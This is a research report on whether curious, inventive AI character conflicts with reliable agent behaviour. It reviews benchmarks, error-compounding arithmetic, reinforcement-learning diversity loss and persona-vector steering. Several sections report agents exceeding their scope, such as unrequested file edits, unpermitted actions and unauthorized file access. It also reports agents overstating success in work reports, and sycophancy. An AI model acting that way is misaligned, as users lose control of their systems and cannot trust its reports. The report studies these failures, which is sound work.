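# Is there a tradeoff between exploratory character and procedural reliability in AI agents?

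## What is being asked, and how each side is measured

AI companies sell the same language models for two different jobs. One is conversation, where companies train the models to be curious, warm, playful and full of ideas, partly because people pick a favourite model for its personality. The other is work as an agent, where the model uses tools to carry out a long task, such as editing files or issuing refunds, and has to follow instructions, keep to the task and report accurately what it did. Some people suspect that the qualities that make a model good at conversation also make it less reliable as an agent, but few researchers have tested this directly.

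A chat model asked why a piece of code runs slowly might answer and then digress into the history of sorting algorithms. The reader loses half a minute, and many readers will enjoy the digression. A coding agent asked the same question can change the project. If it answers and then rewrites three files as well, the owner has to find the edits, judge them and perhaps undo them. Lim and Neo (2026) tested this situation in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. Their simulated user asks only "how" and "why" questions and never requests a change. Of the three models they tested, Moonshot's Kimi K3 treated such questions as instructions about twice as often as the next model. The digression and the edits look alike from outside, but it is disputed whether they come from one underlying tendency.

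### How a model gets a character

In the first stage of training, a language model adjusts billions of internal numbers until it can predict the next fragment of text across a huge body of writing. It can then continue a love letter or a tax form, but it has no settled manner of its own. Developers then train it further. In fine-tuning, the model learns from examples they have chosen, such as courteous and accurate answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, which are scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score, called the reward, can come from human ratings, another model's judgement or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Whoever deploys the finished model can add a system prompt, meaning standing instructions that the model reads before the user's first message.

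Character training applies these ordinary methods to traits, values and manner. In the 2026 lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*, Lambert quotes a passage that a researcher extracted from a Claude model, describing "an intellectual curiosity that delights in learning and discussing ideas across every domain". Anthropic confirmed that it had trained its models on the document behind that passage, so the curiosity is deliberate. Lambert also ranks three ways of controlling character. Prompting is surprisingly effective, but its effect does not last. Researchers can also shift a running model's internal activity along directions known as persona vectors. Training has the deepest effect.

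Rewards can also produce a character that nobody intended. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had tuned on users' thumbs-up ratings, and the model began to flatter people and encourage bad ideas. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or useful. Lambert notes that neither OpenAI's offline tests nor its trials on live users caught the problem before release.

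### Agents and their harnesses

A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries out the request and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is done. The full record of one run is called a trajectory. The software and its standing instructions are called the harness. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are two widely used harnesses.

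Harnesses complicate almost every comparison between models. A harness supplies the prompts, tools and control logic, and manages what the model keeps in view. For that reason, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, ran each company's models in that company's own harness, which is also how customers use them. A gap between Claude and GPT in their results therefore reflects both the models and their harnesses. For four models with downloadable weights, they used Claude Code throughout, which removes the difference in harness. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their tasks, provides some evidence that harnesses affect behaviour, tracing part of the misbehaviour to agent design and tool interfaces.

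### Three things inside "exploratory character"

People use "exploratory character" to cover traits that don't always occur together: engaging style (warmth, humour and enthusiasm), inventiveness (producing unusual ideas) and initiative (acting beyond the literal request). For example, a model can be inventive but dry, or cheerful while doing only what the user asked.

Ordinary benchmarks don't capture style. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which presents a toolkit for measuring tone and manner, gives an example in which several models all expand the acronym HTTP correctly, but the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o uses more bold type and emoji than the API version. Artificial Analysis, the testing firm behind the *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*, also runs a personality benchmark that scores 30 judged traits of how models communicate, separately from whether they are correct. Inventiveness is harder to score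 because variety is easy to count but worthless if the ideas are bad. Initiative appears in the same trajectories that researchers search for overstepping, which causes some difficulty later in this report.

It seems safer to measure what models do than to rely on a human personality test. The most common such test, the Big Five, describes people by openness (curiosity and taste for novelty), conscientiousness (care and self-discipline), extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Openness resembles inventiveness and conscientiousness resembles reliability, so the scores might appear to show the tradeoff directly. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) reports a validated test of this kind for 18 models and concludes that it measures their personality reliably. However, in *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues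 (2026) gave a Big Five inventory to 244 models from 49 families and found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits were also nearly indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92. If four traits rise and fall together, the questionnaire can hardly show one of them increasing at another's expense.

### Four things inside "procedural reliability"

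Reliability also has several parts: being consistent across runs, staying in scope, finishing long tasks and reporting truthfully. An agent that succeeds at one of these may still fail at the others.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats staying in scope as a matter of authorization rather than capability: an agent can complete the task and still do damage through sensible-looking steps that the user never sanctioned. This is hard to test because if the prompt lists what is off limits, the agent only has to check its actions against the list, whereas real users rarely write one and leave the agent to infer the limits. Lim and Neo reduced the artificiality by cutting real coding sessions midway and having another model play the user from there. Across 900 such continuations, the three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 on a ten-point scale of overreach, and about seven in ten runs scored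 the minimum. Scores varied more by scenario than by model. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* reports a figure that sounds higher, but it is for the worst agent tested, which modified unrelated files in 21.5% of file-management runs.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours, with partial credit for subtasks. The effect of task length varied by domain. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

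Agents do worst on truthful reporting. Smyth and colleagues asked twelve models to review sets of files small enough to fit in the model's context window, then compared each final report with the trajectory. Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs, even under a generous threshold that counted a file as touched if the agent saw a single line unique to it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report misled the reader by either claiming a full review or omitting the gap. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts 339 false or unsupported claims by type, and 69.3% of them overstated success. That percentage is a share of the false claims and doesn't measure how often agents make them.

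### Consistency and pass^k

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced the best-known measure of consistency, pass^k. This is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is only 43% (0.9^8).

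To estimate the figure, researchers run a task n times, count the c successes, and take the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With four runs, three successes and k = 2, there are six pairs of runs, and both runs succeed in three of them, so the estimate is 0.5.

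An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and it suits problems where a checker can identify a successful attempt. An agent that solves a task half the time has a pass@8 of 99.6% but a pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts succeed, of only 0.4%. The same behaviour therefore rates very well when one success is enough and very poorly when every attempt must succeed.

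In τ-bench, the agent reads a company's policy in its system prompt, talks to a customer played by another language model, and uses tools to look up or change records. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money, and wants to know how much each would save. The agent passes if the only change it makes to the records is the return of the bottle and its messages contain both 54.04 and 41.64, whether or not it also chats pleasantly.

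GPT-4o, the best model Yao and colleagues tested in 2024, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on one try and just under 25% on all eight tries. If every task had the same 61% chance of success on each independent try, the second figure would be about 2%. The actual figure is higher because tasks differ in difficulty. For example, an agent that always solves 22 of 100 tasks, never solves 18, and solves each of the other 60 with probability 0.65 per try would score 61% on one try and 24% on all eight. Nearly all of that 24% comes from the 22 easy tasks. Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo more than 40 times per task, and its success rates varied widely from task to task.

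pass^k therefore reflects both an agent's ability and its consistency. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They compute (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the agent's success rate on that task, and average the results. A task's value is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The imaginary agent above scores 0.45, while one that solved every task 61% of the time would have the same one-try result but score 0.05. Low consistency does not show that an agent has an exploratory temperament, because both teams set the agent's sampling randomness to zero where the model allowed it, and much of the variation in τ-bench presumably came from the simulated customer's wording.

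Scores have risen a lot since 2024. Leading models now routinely score above 80% on one try in τ-bench's older domains, according to *𝜏-knowledge*, a paper from Sierra, which built the benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the original 50 tasks in the airline domain because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Sierra's newer banking test requires agents to search 698 documents for the rules that apply. In March 2026 the best model passed 25.5% of the tasks on one try and 9.3% on all four tries, and GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%. By the start of December 2026 the best one-try score that Artificial Analysis had recorded was 51.3%, from Qwen3.8 Max. Reliability has improved more slowly than ability. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest being GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found only small gains in overall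 reliability.

### Which tradeoff?

Three parts on one side and four on the other give twelve possible pairings, and evidence about one pairing does not automatically apply to the others. For example, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports more errors from warmer models. That result concerns engaging style and something close to truthful reporting, and it does not show whether an inventive agent drifts out of scope.

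The clearest conflict is between inventiveness and consistency. Rabanser and colleagues observe that a brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but do its job badly, while a software pipeline needs the same output from the same input. These two uses need different behavior, which creates a conflict within a single model only if it cannot vary its output in the first and keep it steady in the second.

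Initiative and scope are even more closely related, partly because of how they are defined. If every unrequested action counts as both initiative and a breach of scope, the tradeoff is true by definition. A fairer test separates suggesting or looking from changing things. In its banking trajectories, Sierra found that the strongest agents kept searching the documents whenever the customer raised something new. Weaker behaviour consisted of doing the expected job and then taking extra actions without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute alongside a card replacement.

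Some of the tension may also be between two parts of reliability: finishing a task and staying within its scope. Lim and Neo relay Moonshot's guess that Kimi K3's excessive proactiveness stems from training on long tasks. If so, the model exceeds its scope because it was trained to finish the job, and a playful personality has little to do with it.

People may be making one of three claims about any of these pairings. The strongest is that the traits conflict by nature, so no training method could give a model both in full. A single model that clearly had both would refute it. A weaker claim is that the traits conflict under present training because of the rewards and examples used today, and that a different method could avoid the conflict. To support this claim, researchers would need to show that changing a trait in one model, with everything else held constant, lowers reliability, and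 that some other method keeps the trait without lowering reliability.

The remaining claim is that the conflict is only apparent. One company's models may be both livelier and less careful than another's because the two differ in size, data, rewards and harness, without either trait causing the other. Comparisons between model families cannot rule this out, however many users agree on them. Comparing versions within a family is a bit better because the company stays the same. Sierra describes Claude Opus 4.7 as better than the more eager Opus 4.6 at stopping at the right point, but Sierra did not measure whether the newer model was any less curious or inventive in conversation.

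## Reasons to expect a tradeoff and reasons to doubt one

Three mechanisms could make a model with an exploratory character a less reliable agent. Small deviations can add up over a long task. A habit that training rewards in conversation can spread to tool use, because the model uses the same weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) for both. And effort that goes into training one trait is not available for the other. All three mechanisms are plausible, but none makes a conflict inevitable.

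### Small errors over many steps

If an agent has the same probability p of getting through each step without an uncorrected error, and one such error ruins the task, it completes a task of t steps with probability p^t. An agent with a 0.1% chance of an uncorrected error per step finishes a 200-step task 82% of the time (0.999^200). At 0.5% per step, it finishes 37% of the time. In a conversation of two or three replies, both agents would look almost perfect, and a tester would need about 3,000 single-step trials of each to tell them apart reliably. If a tendency to make unusual moves raised the error rate by this much, it could go unnoticed in chat and still cause many long tasks to fail.

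Repair can reverse the ranking. If the second agent notices and fixes nine errors in ten, its rate of unrepaired errors falls to 0.05% per step and it finishes 90% of the time. It then does better than the first agent, which errs a fifth as often but fixes nothing. Reliability depends on the rate of unrepaired errors, so a count of all an agent's errors is a poor guide to it.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula to show that an agent's success rate falls to a given level s at a task length of ln(s)/ln(p) steps. The last column below gives this length for the two agents.

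| Chance of error per step | Share of errors repaired | Success over 200 steps | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | 82% | 693 steps |
| 0.5% | none | 37% | 138 steps |
| 0.5% | 50% | 61% | 277 steps |
| 0.5% | 80% | 82% | 693 steps |
| 0.5% | 90% | 90% | 1,386 steps |

Sinha and colleagues treat the constant error rate as a simplification, and their experiment contradicts it. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number, and asked them to look up one word per turn and keep a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The best performer, Qwen3-32B, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. They then planted errors in the earlier turns and found that the more mistakes a model's history contained, the more it went on to make. Larger models had the same problem, but models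 that reason before answering did not. For models without such reasoning, compounding is therefore worse than the formula implies.

It is also unclear whether agents fail at a constant rate on realistic tasks. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that they do, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord later concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this conclusion cannot be drawn from curves of success against task length. If an agent fails quickly on some tasks and rarely on others, nearly all its successes on long tasks come from the second group, and its failure rate appears to fall even if it is constant within every task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, and Zhao analyzed them using public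 data from METR, which measures how long a task agents can complete. For five frontier models, the results were evidence against a constant or falling rate. That finding depends on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, and in a newer release it also depended on the source of the human completion times.

### What repair requires

In practice, agents repair far fewer than nine in ten errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 runs on web and desktop tasks and identified 1,403 errors. The agents fixed 725 of these (52%) without help. The share ranged from 46% to 66% across three models on desktop tasks and was 33% for a fourth model on web tasks. With a repair rate of about 50%, the error-prone agent in the table is still well behind the careful one.

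Repairing an error can also help an agent later in the same task. Duan and colleagues report that fixing one error can help an agent fix later errors of the same type and complete the whole task, although easier tasks probably make both repair and completion more likely. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports a similar pattern in coding agents, which recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. While recovery was still possible, agents responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs but in only 37% of failed runs.

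A higher correction rate doesn't always make up for a higher error rate. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) cites a comparison in which GPT-3.5 got 66% of answers right at first and corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model got 94% right and corrected 16.7%. These rates leave GPT-3.5 with about 25 wrong answers in every 100 and the strongest model with 5. GPT-3.5 is very old, but the same arithmetic applies to any pair of models.

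Some errors are also hard to undo. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentRewind* that an early mistake can spread through the agent's working memory and the files or systems it is changing. Their software saves checkpoints so that the agent can return to an earlier state while keeping what it learned from the failed attempt, and this raised success rates. An agent's ability to repair its mistakes therefore depends partly on its harness rather than its character.

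Where repair does depend on the agent, it may require some exploration. One agent in Duan and colleagues' data typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of an airline's departure field, noticed the mistake, reopened the airline's site and resumed the search. They also describe an agent that keeps switching between two product pages without learning anything new, and must break out of that routine to make progress. Exploration alone is not enough, though, and *Failure as a Process* recommends that agents confirm what caused an error before they continue to fix it. An inventive repair can also take an agent out of scope. For example, an agent that cannot open a file might finish its task by getting access in a way the file's owner never authorized.

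### Stability and plasticity in people

Psychologists have studied a similar pair of needs in humans. *Cybernetic Big Five Theory* (DeYoung, 2014) describes people as goal-directed systems that act, compare the result with what they wanted and adjust. Such a system has to protect its current goals from disruption and explore when its expectations fail. DeYoung links these needs to two broad factors above the Big Five, stability and plasticity. Conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism share stability, while extraversion and openness share plasticity.

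In this theory, the opposite of stability is instability and the opposite of plasticity is rigidity, so one person can be both stable and plastic. Exploration can distract people from a goal or give them a better way to reach it, and DeYoung expects stability and conscientiousness to influence which happens. After a serious breakdown, such as losing a job, people recover only by exploring, for example through trial and error or by seeking advice. Extreme plasticity can still threaten stability, and vice versa.

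The measured correlations between stability and plasticity are positive or close to zero. *Higher-order factors of the Big Five predict conformity* (DeYoung, Peterson and Higgins, 2002) found correlations of 0.45 among 245 students and 0.53 among 222 other people, using self-ratings. In the 2014 paper, DeYoung attributes such results to rating bias, because the correlation usually disappears when several people rate the same person. *Are the metatraits fact or artifact?* (DeYoung, Tai and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this and other sources of bias and found both factors, but no consistent correlation between them. *The General Factor of Personality* (van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and Bakker, 2010), a meta-analysis, argues instead for a single general factor above both, which would mean that stability and plasticity tend to rise together.

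Openness and conscientiousness are not consistently negatively correlated either. In the 2002 study, their correlation on one questionnaire was 0.15 for the students and 0.26 for the other group, but on a second questionnaire it was −0.07 for the same students. *Who excels in online learning in Japan?* reports a correlation of 0.15. There are exceptions, such as the −0.32 in *Performance Monitoring and Correct Response Significance in Conscientious Individuals*, but even that correlation is moderate, so many people can still be high in both traits.

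One finding from 2002 points toward a tradeoff. DeYoung, Peterson and Higgins measured conformity by asking people whether they lied, gossiped, cheated or littered. Among people of equal stability, the more plastic ones reported less conformity. However, *More Madness than Genius* (2022) objects that before the adjustment for stability, conformity in the same data was almost unrelated to extraversion and openness (correlations between −0.13 and 0.04).

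Researchers disagree about whether plasticity is a single trait. *No Evidence for A Higher-Oder Plasticity Factor* (2020) modelled 15 narrower traits and found that extraversion and openness were nearly uncorrelated. DeYoung replied in the comments with another analysis of the same data, which put the correlation between the two at 0.27. If the critics are right, exploration is not one trait even in humans, and there is less reason to expect engaging style, inventiveness and initiative to occur together in models.

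DeYoung's reasoning carries over to models better than the correlations do. An agent that acts, reads the result and tries again also has to protect its goal and adapt when a plan fails. The terms stability and plasticity come from research on artificial neural networks, where Grossberg observed in 1987 that networks that had learned to classify objects reliably often collapsed when they met a new object that combined features of familiar ones. The correlations describe differences between people, which come from genes and experience, whereas differences between models come from their data and rewards. We also can't infer from a correlation across people what would happen if someone raised one person's openness, which is closer to what a developer does in character training. The human evidence makes it harder to argue that exploration and reliability conflict in every goal-directed system,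 but it leaves open whether they conflict under today's training methods.

### One set of weights for every setting

A model uses the same weights for chatting and coding. If raters reward playful asides in conversation, training strengthens whatever internal features produce them, and some of those features may also be active when the model edits a file. In OpenAI's goblin episode, for example, a verbal habit from one chat personality turned up in unrelated work.

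*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that traits and skills depend on some of the same parts of a model. The researchers identified neurons that were more active in text showing a high or low level of a Big Five trait, then strengthened or suppressed them while the model answered test questions. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each of the ten trait settings improved instruction-following, by 10.9 to 15.1 points on average, and worsened performance on a set of reasoning problems.

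Oddly, high and low settings of the same trait had similar effects, which suggests that part of the change came from disturbing the model, whichever trait the researchers chose. Comparing high with low settings is more informative. High openness usually did better than low openness, the opposite of what we would expect from a simple tradeoff. Chen and colleagues did not train the models, so their experiment cannot show how far a habit rewarded in training would spread.

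A model that uses the same weights for every task need not show the same habits in all of them, because its output also depends on the preceding text. DeYoung similarly describes human traits as tendencies that appear in response to particular kinds of situation. If training rewards jokes in conversation and penalizes them in code, the model may learn to joke only in conversation. Useful habits can also spread between tasks. For example, a model that learns to check its work while coding may give more accurate answers in chat.

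### Competing uses of training

The idea that exploration and reliable execution compete for resources is older than language models. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, studied how organizations divide their efforts between exploration and exploitation. Exploration includes search, experimentation, risk-taking and play, while exploitation includes refinement, efficiency and execution. An organization that only explores runs many experiments but develops few of the ideas, while one that only exploits keeps improving at a method that may be inferior.

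March argued that organizations tend to drift toward exploitation because its rewards are quicker, clearer and more certain. Each success also improves the skill behind it, so the same method is more likely to succeed again. In March's simulation, 50 people hold beliefs about 30 facts. They adopt beliefs from a shared organizational code, and the code changes to reflect the beliefs of people who are more accurate than it is. The organization's beliefs ended up more accurate when people adopted the code slowly, because only people who still disagreed with the code could improve it.

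Developers face similar choices. They have limited computing power and staff time, and if they combine several aims into one reward, a change that improves one score may lower another. But March was describing how organizations learn, so his argument applies less closely to a finished model. A developer can let a model explore widely during training and still release one that behaves consistently, or can pay for more training in both areas. Aims also conflict most when they require different behaviour in the same situation, and greeting a user warmly usually doesn't interfere with editing a file correctly.

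### Training for correct answers and loss of variety

March's argument also implies that training for reliability may reduce inventiveness. Many developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check determines the reward. This feedback is quick and clear, and March expected exploitation to prevail over exploration under those conditions. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, describes in similar terms models that give up exploration for short-sighted exploitation. It adds that rewarding a fixed answer format can also reduce variety.

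Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a set, and after training it always solves 60% of them and never solves the rest. Its success rate on one try rises from 10% to 60%. But with 64 tries per problem, the original model would solve 99.9% of the set at least once, while the trained model would still solve 60%. The trained model is much more consistent, as measured by pass^k, but it has lost solutions that the original could occasionally find.

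Researchers have found a milder version of this in real models. According to *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained this way could do better than their base models on one try but worse when both had many tries. *Unlocking Exploration in RLVR* (2025) calls this a precision-diversity tradeoff.

*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) measured how much a Qwen-2.5 model's correct solutions differed from one another. On grade-school maths problems, the score fell from 0.59 before training to 0.38 after training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. On olympiad problems it fell only from 0.48 to 0.44.

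Greater consistency is not always an improvement. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) collected 256 responses to each question from two small Qwen models and measured the entropy of the final answers, which is how widely they varied. Entropy fell after training at every level of difficulty, including on questions the original model almost never got right. On the harder questions, the trained model often settled on a wrong answer and became less likely to find the right one even occasionally.

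Other researchers question how much a fall in entropy means. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that a model's outputs can become less varied because it makes fewer errors, stops rephrasing the same solution or loses good alternatives. Only the last is a real loss of inventiveness, and overall entropy doesn't show which one occurred. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that lower entropy went with less varied responses, but that performance could keep improving without a loss of entropy. In models whose entropy fell more, confidence also matched accuracy less well. An agent with that problem is harder to trust when it reports that a task is done, so preserving variety might even help reliability.

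Several groups have changed the training method to limit the loss of variety. *Unlocking Exploration in RLVR* gives extra reward for correct answers that the model gave with low confidence. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) changes the training term that limits how far a model moves from its starting point, so that the model keeps rehearsing what it could do before. These methods suggest that the loss depends at least partly on how developers train models, which fits a tradeoff caused by present methods better than an inherent one. Most of this work uses maths problems, where variety means different routes to an answer that a program can check. A model could lose some of those routes and still be funny, curious and full of ideas in conversation.

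## Experiments that change a trait without retraining

Researchers can learn more from changing one trait in one model than from comparing different companies' models. They can do this without changing the model's weights, either by adding to its internal activity while it runs (steering) or by describing a personality in the system prompt. Both methods take little compute and let researchers test the same model on the same questions with and without the trait. The main weakness of this work is that most studies score answers to short questions, and very few involve agents.

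### Making a persona vector

As a model processes text, it represents each fragment as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. A persona vector is a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a trait. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) presented an automated way to find one, starting from only the trait's name and a description. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, used the same method and gave the quantities involved. For humour, the procedure runs as follows:

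1. Software writes five pairs of opposed system prompts. One prompt in each pair tells the model to be funny, and the other tells it not to be.
2. The model answers 20 questions under each of the ten prompts, which gives 200 answers.
3. For each answer, the researchers record the model's activity at a chosen layer and average it over the whole answer.
4. They subtract the average for the 100 neutral answers from the average for the 100 humorous ones. The difference is the persona vector.
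5. To steer the model, they add a multiple of the vector to its activity while it answers new questions. Another language model then scores the answers for humour from 0 to 100.

If h stands for the activity at the chosen layer, v for the vector and α for the strength of the push, steps 4 and 5 are:

v = (average h over humorous answers) − (average h over neutral answers)

steered h = h + αv

If a layer had only two numbers, averaging (4, 1) in humorous answers and (1, 1) in neutral ones, the vector would be the difference, (3, 0). Steering with α = 0.5 would add 1.5 to the first number and leave the second unchanged. A negative α suppresses the trait. Because both sets of answers respond to the same 20 questions, the subtraction removes most of what they have in common, such as subject matter. Steering tests for cause and effect, because adding a vector that merely accompanied humour would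 not make the answers funnier.

Anthropic concentrated on three unwanted traits, which were evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Steering a model towards sycophancy made it flatter users, and steering it towards hallucination made it invent information. Anthropic also ran experiments with politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. Humour, optimism and politeness are part of an engaging style, while sycophancy and hallucination are close to untruthful reporting. None of these traits matches inventiveness or initiative. The two models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, are also small by current standards.

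### Predicting the effects of fine-tuning

Researchers can also use a persona vector to measure a trait. Anthropic wrote system prompts that encouraged or discouraged a trait to different degrees, and found that the vector became active before the model gave an answer showing that trait. Anthropic also used the vectors before fine-tuning to estimate how much each dataset would strengthen each trait, and the estimates predicted the results well. Even some datasets that seemed to have little to do with character changed it. For example, models trained on wrong answers to maths problems became more malicious and more sycophantic, and made up more facts.

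Anthropic then applied the method to a large collection of real conversations. It fine-tuned models on the examples with the highest estimates for a trait, on those with the lowest, and on a random selection. Models trained on the high examples showed more of the trait than those trained on the random selection, and models trained on the low examples usually showed less. This held even after another language model had filtered out examples that openly displayed the trait.

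Training on answers to vague requests, one kind of flagged example, tended to increase hallucination. This is relevant to agents because they often receive vague requests. A model that learns in conversation to answer any vague question confidently might also fill gaps with guesses when it reports on its work, though this is speculative.

These predictions concerned evil, sycophancy and hallucination, so they don't show whether data chosen for humour or curiosity would also make a model less truthful. The method could help answer that, since a developer can measure any training set against any vector. For example, someone who wanted a funnier model could check the proposed examples against the hallucination vector before training.

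### What steering does to general ability

Anthropic found that subtracting an unwanted trait's vector from a fine-tuned model weakened the trait but could also lower the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Adding the vector during training instead, to limit the trait's spread, caused little or no loss. There is no obvious reason why making a model less sycophantic would reduce its general knowledge, so the loss probably came from interfering with the finished model's activity rather than from the change in character.

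Izawa and colleagues looked at this side effect more closely in the same two models, using three personality traits (humorous, passionate and helpless) and Anthropic's three unwanted ones. They scored each answer for coherence as well as for the trait. Coherence declined sooner and more steeply when they pushed a trait up than when they pushed it down. For every trait except hallucination, MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, fell modestly, but only after coherence had begun to collapse.

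Checking only the MMLU score would therefore miss the incoherence in the answers of a model steered towards humour. Izawa and colleagues found evidence that humour itself does not make a model incoherent, because much of the damage depended on where they applied the steering. They traced the six traits to three attention heads in each model and then steered only those heads. Attention heads are small components that carry information from one part of the text to another.

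The comparison used the average trait score that each method could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or more out of 100. For humour in the Qwen model, the usual method reached 17.8 and the three-head method reached 60.7. Since the model could become much funnier while staying coherent, humour itself did not cause the incoherence.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, prompting the Qwen model to show a trait and then switching off the heads responsible. The trait faded, while coherence and MMLU scores held steady and IFEval scores did not drop. This bears on the worry that habits from conversation will spread to tool use, because in these models, at least, the parts that produce a style seem largely separate from those that follow instructions. The separation was less clean for harmful traits, where steering the three heads sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores more than the usual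 method did. In two larger models, the relevant heads were spread over several layers.

### Traits that models already have

Steering can show the effect of increasing a trait only if the trait has room to increase. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They classed a trait as natural if the model scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it. All nine traits they associated with agents, including curious, autonomous, resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. At the strongest setting, steering raised these nine traits by an average of 3.8 points in one model and 2.4 in the other. For general traits such as sarcasm and optimism, the averages were 21.4 and 11.3.

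So both models were already curious and goal-oriented, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two traits can't coexist. However, the evidence comes from the models' written answers to questions, such as how to proceed when a teammate agent has stopped because the user's instructions were ambiguous and the deadline is close. A model can describe a sensible plan and then fail to follow it over 50 tool calls.

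Other researchers have found the same ceiling. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) notes that models are agreeable by default, which can limit attempts to make them more so. Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, say the same of openness. On a scale from 0 to 1, steering raised measured openness in a small Gemma model by only 0.10, compared with 0.64 for extraversion. If steering barely changes how open a model is, we can't learn much from a null result about how greater openness would affect the model's work.

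### High and low openness compared

Chen and colleagues, whose study of trait-related neurons came up earlier, avoided part of this problem by steering each Big Five trait both up and down in eight open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models took six tests: IFEval for following instructions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA for expert knowledge, BBH and MuSR for multi-step reasoning, and GSM8K for school maths. Each model answered the same questions in every condition, with sampling randomness set to zero.

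On average, models scored 11.2 points higher with high openness than with low openness, and 5.8 points higher with high conscientiousness than with low. Scores were higher with high openness in 90.5% of the combinations of model and test, and with high conscientiousness in 88.1%. Chen and colleagues also report that high openness beat low openness on seven of eight benchmarks, but they name eight models and only six benchmarks, so that count may be wrong and the averages are a safer guide.

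The more open setting usually did better on tests that reward care, such as following instructions and reasoning through several steps, and so did the more conscientious setting. This is evidence against the strongest version of the tradeoff, in which openness and careful work conflict by nature. If they did, we would expect the more open setting to do worse on at least these tests.

This evidence isn't conclusive, though. Chen and colleagues steered one trait at a time, so they never tested a model steered high on both. The gap could also come mainly from damage at the low settings. Every setting made the models of 7 to 9 billion parameters worse at reasoning, and low extraversion lowered their BBH scores by 39.5 points, which looks more like general damage than an effect of being reserved. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the effects on reasoning shrank almost to the level of noise, so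 they may not apply to much larger models.

When Handa and colleagues steered the Gemma model towards conscientiousness, its MMLU accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, while steering it towards openness lowered accuracy by only 3. Comparing these drops directly would be misleading, because they used more than twice the steering strength for conscientiousness, and it changed the measured trait about three times as much.

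Chen and colleagues also tried choosing a personality for each question. Their software found the most similar earlier question and recommended every personality setting that had solved it. On MuSR this raised the score from 54.1% to 78.7%. However, they counted a question as solved if any of the recommended settings solved it, which resembles pass@k. An agent that has to pick one setting would probably gain much less.

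### Why short questions are weak evidence

The same caution applies to most results in this area, because short tests miss several of the ways agents fail. One is the accumulation of rare errors. If steering raised a model's error rate on IFEval's 541 prompts from 0.1% to 0.5%, the gap between the two agents in the earlier example, the model would fail only about two more prompts, too few to notice.

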